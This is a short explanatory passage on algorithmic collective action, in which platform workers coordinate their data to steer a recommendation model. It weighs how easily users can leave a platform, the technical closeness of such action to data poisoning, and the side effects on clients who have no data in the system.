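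Members of a group are also in a stronger position if they can leave. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of research on predictions that influence what they predict, describes a simple economic model in which a monopoly has the most power to steer its users. In that model, if two platforms are perfect substitutes, neither can steer its users. Few real platforms are that easy to replace. A freelancer who switches platforms may lose years of reviews, which makes influence over the current platform more valuable.

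Hardt and colleagues present collective action as a legitimate response by people whose interests differ from the company's. They acknowledge that it is technically close to data poisoning, in which attackers corrupt a model by tampering with its training data. A company may be unable to distinguish workers who want fairer treatment from fraudsters who want undeserved recommendations, and may try to block both.

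The results that make collective action promising for workers are also troubling for others. If fewer than 100 people out of 30,000 can change what a model does, the rest may have to live with a change they never discussed. Collective action also does not help people if the system affects them but does not learn from their data. A client of the freelancers, for example, might hire the wrong person because of the altered labels, but has no data in the system to push back with.
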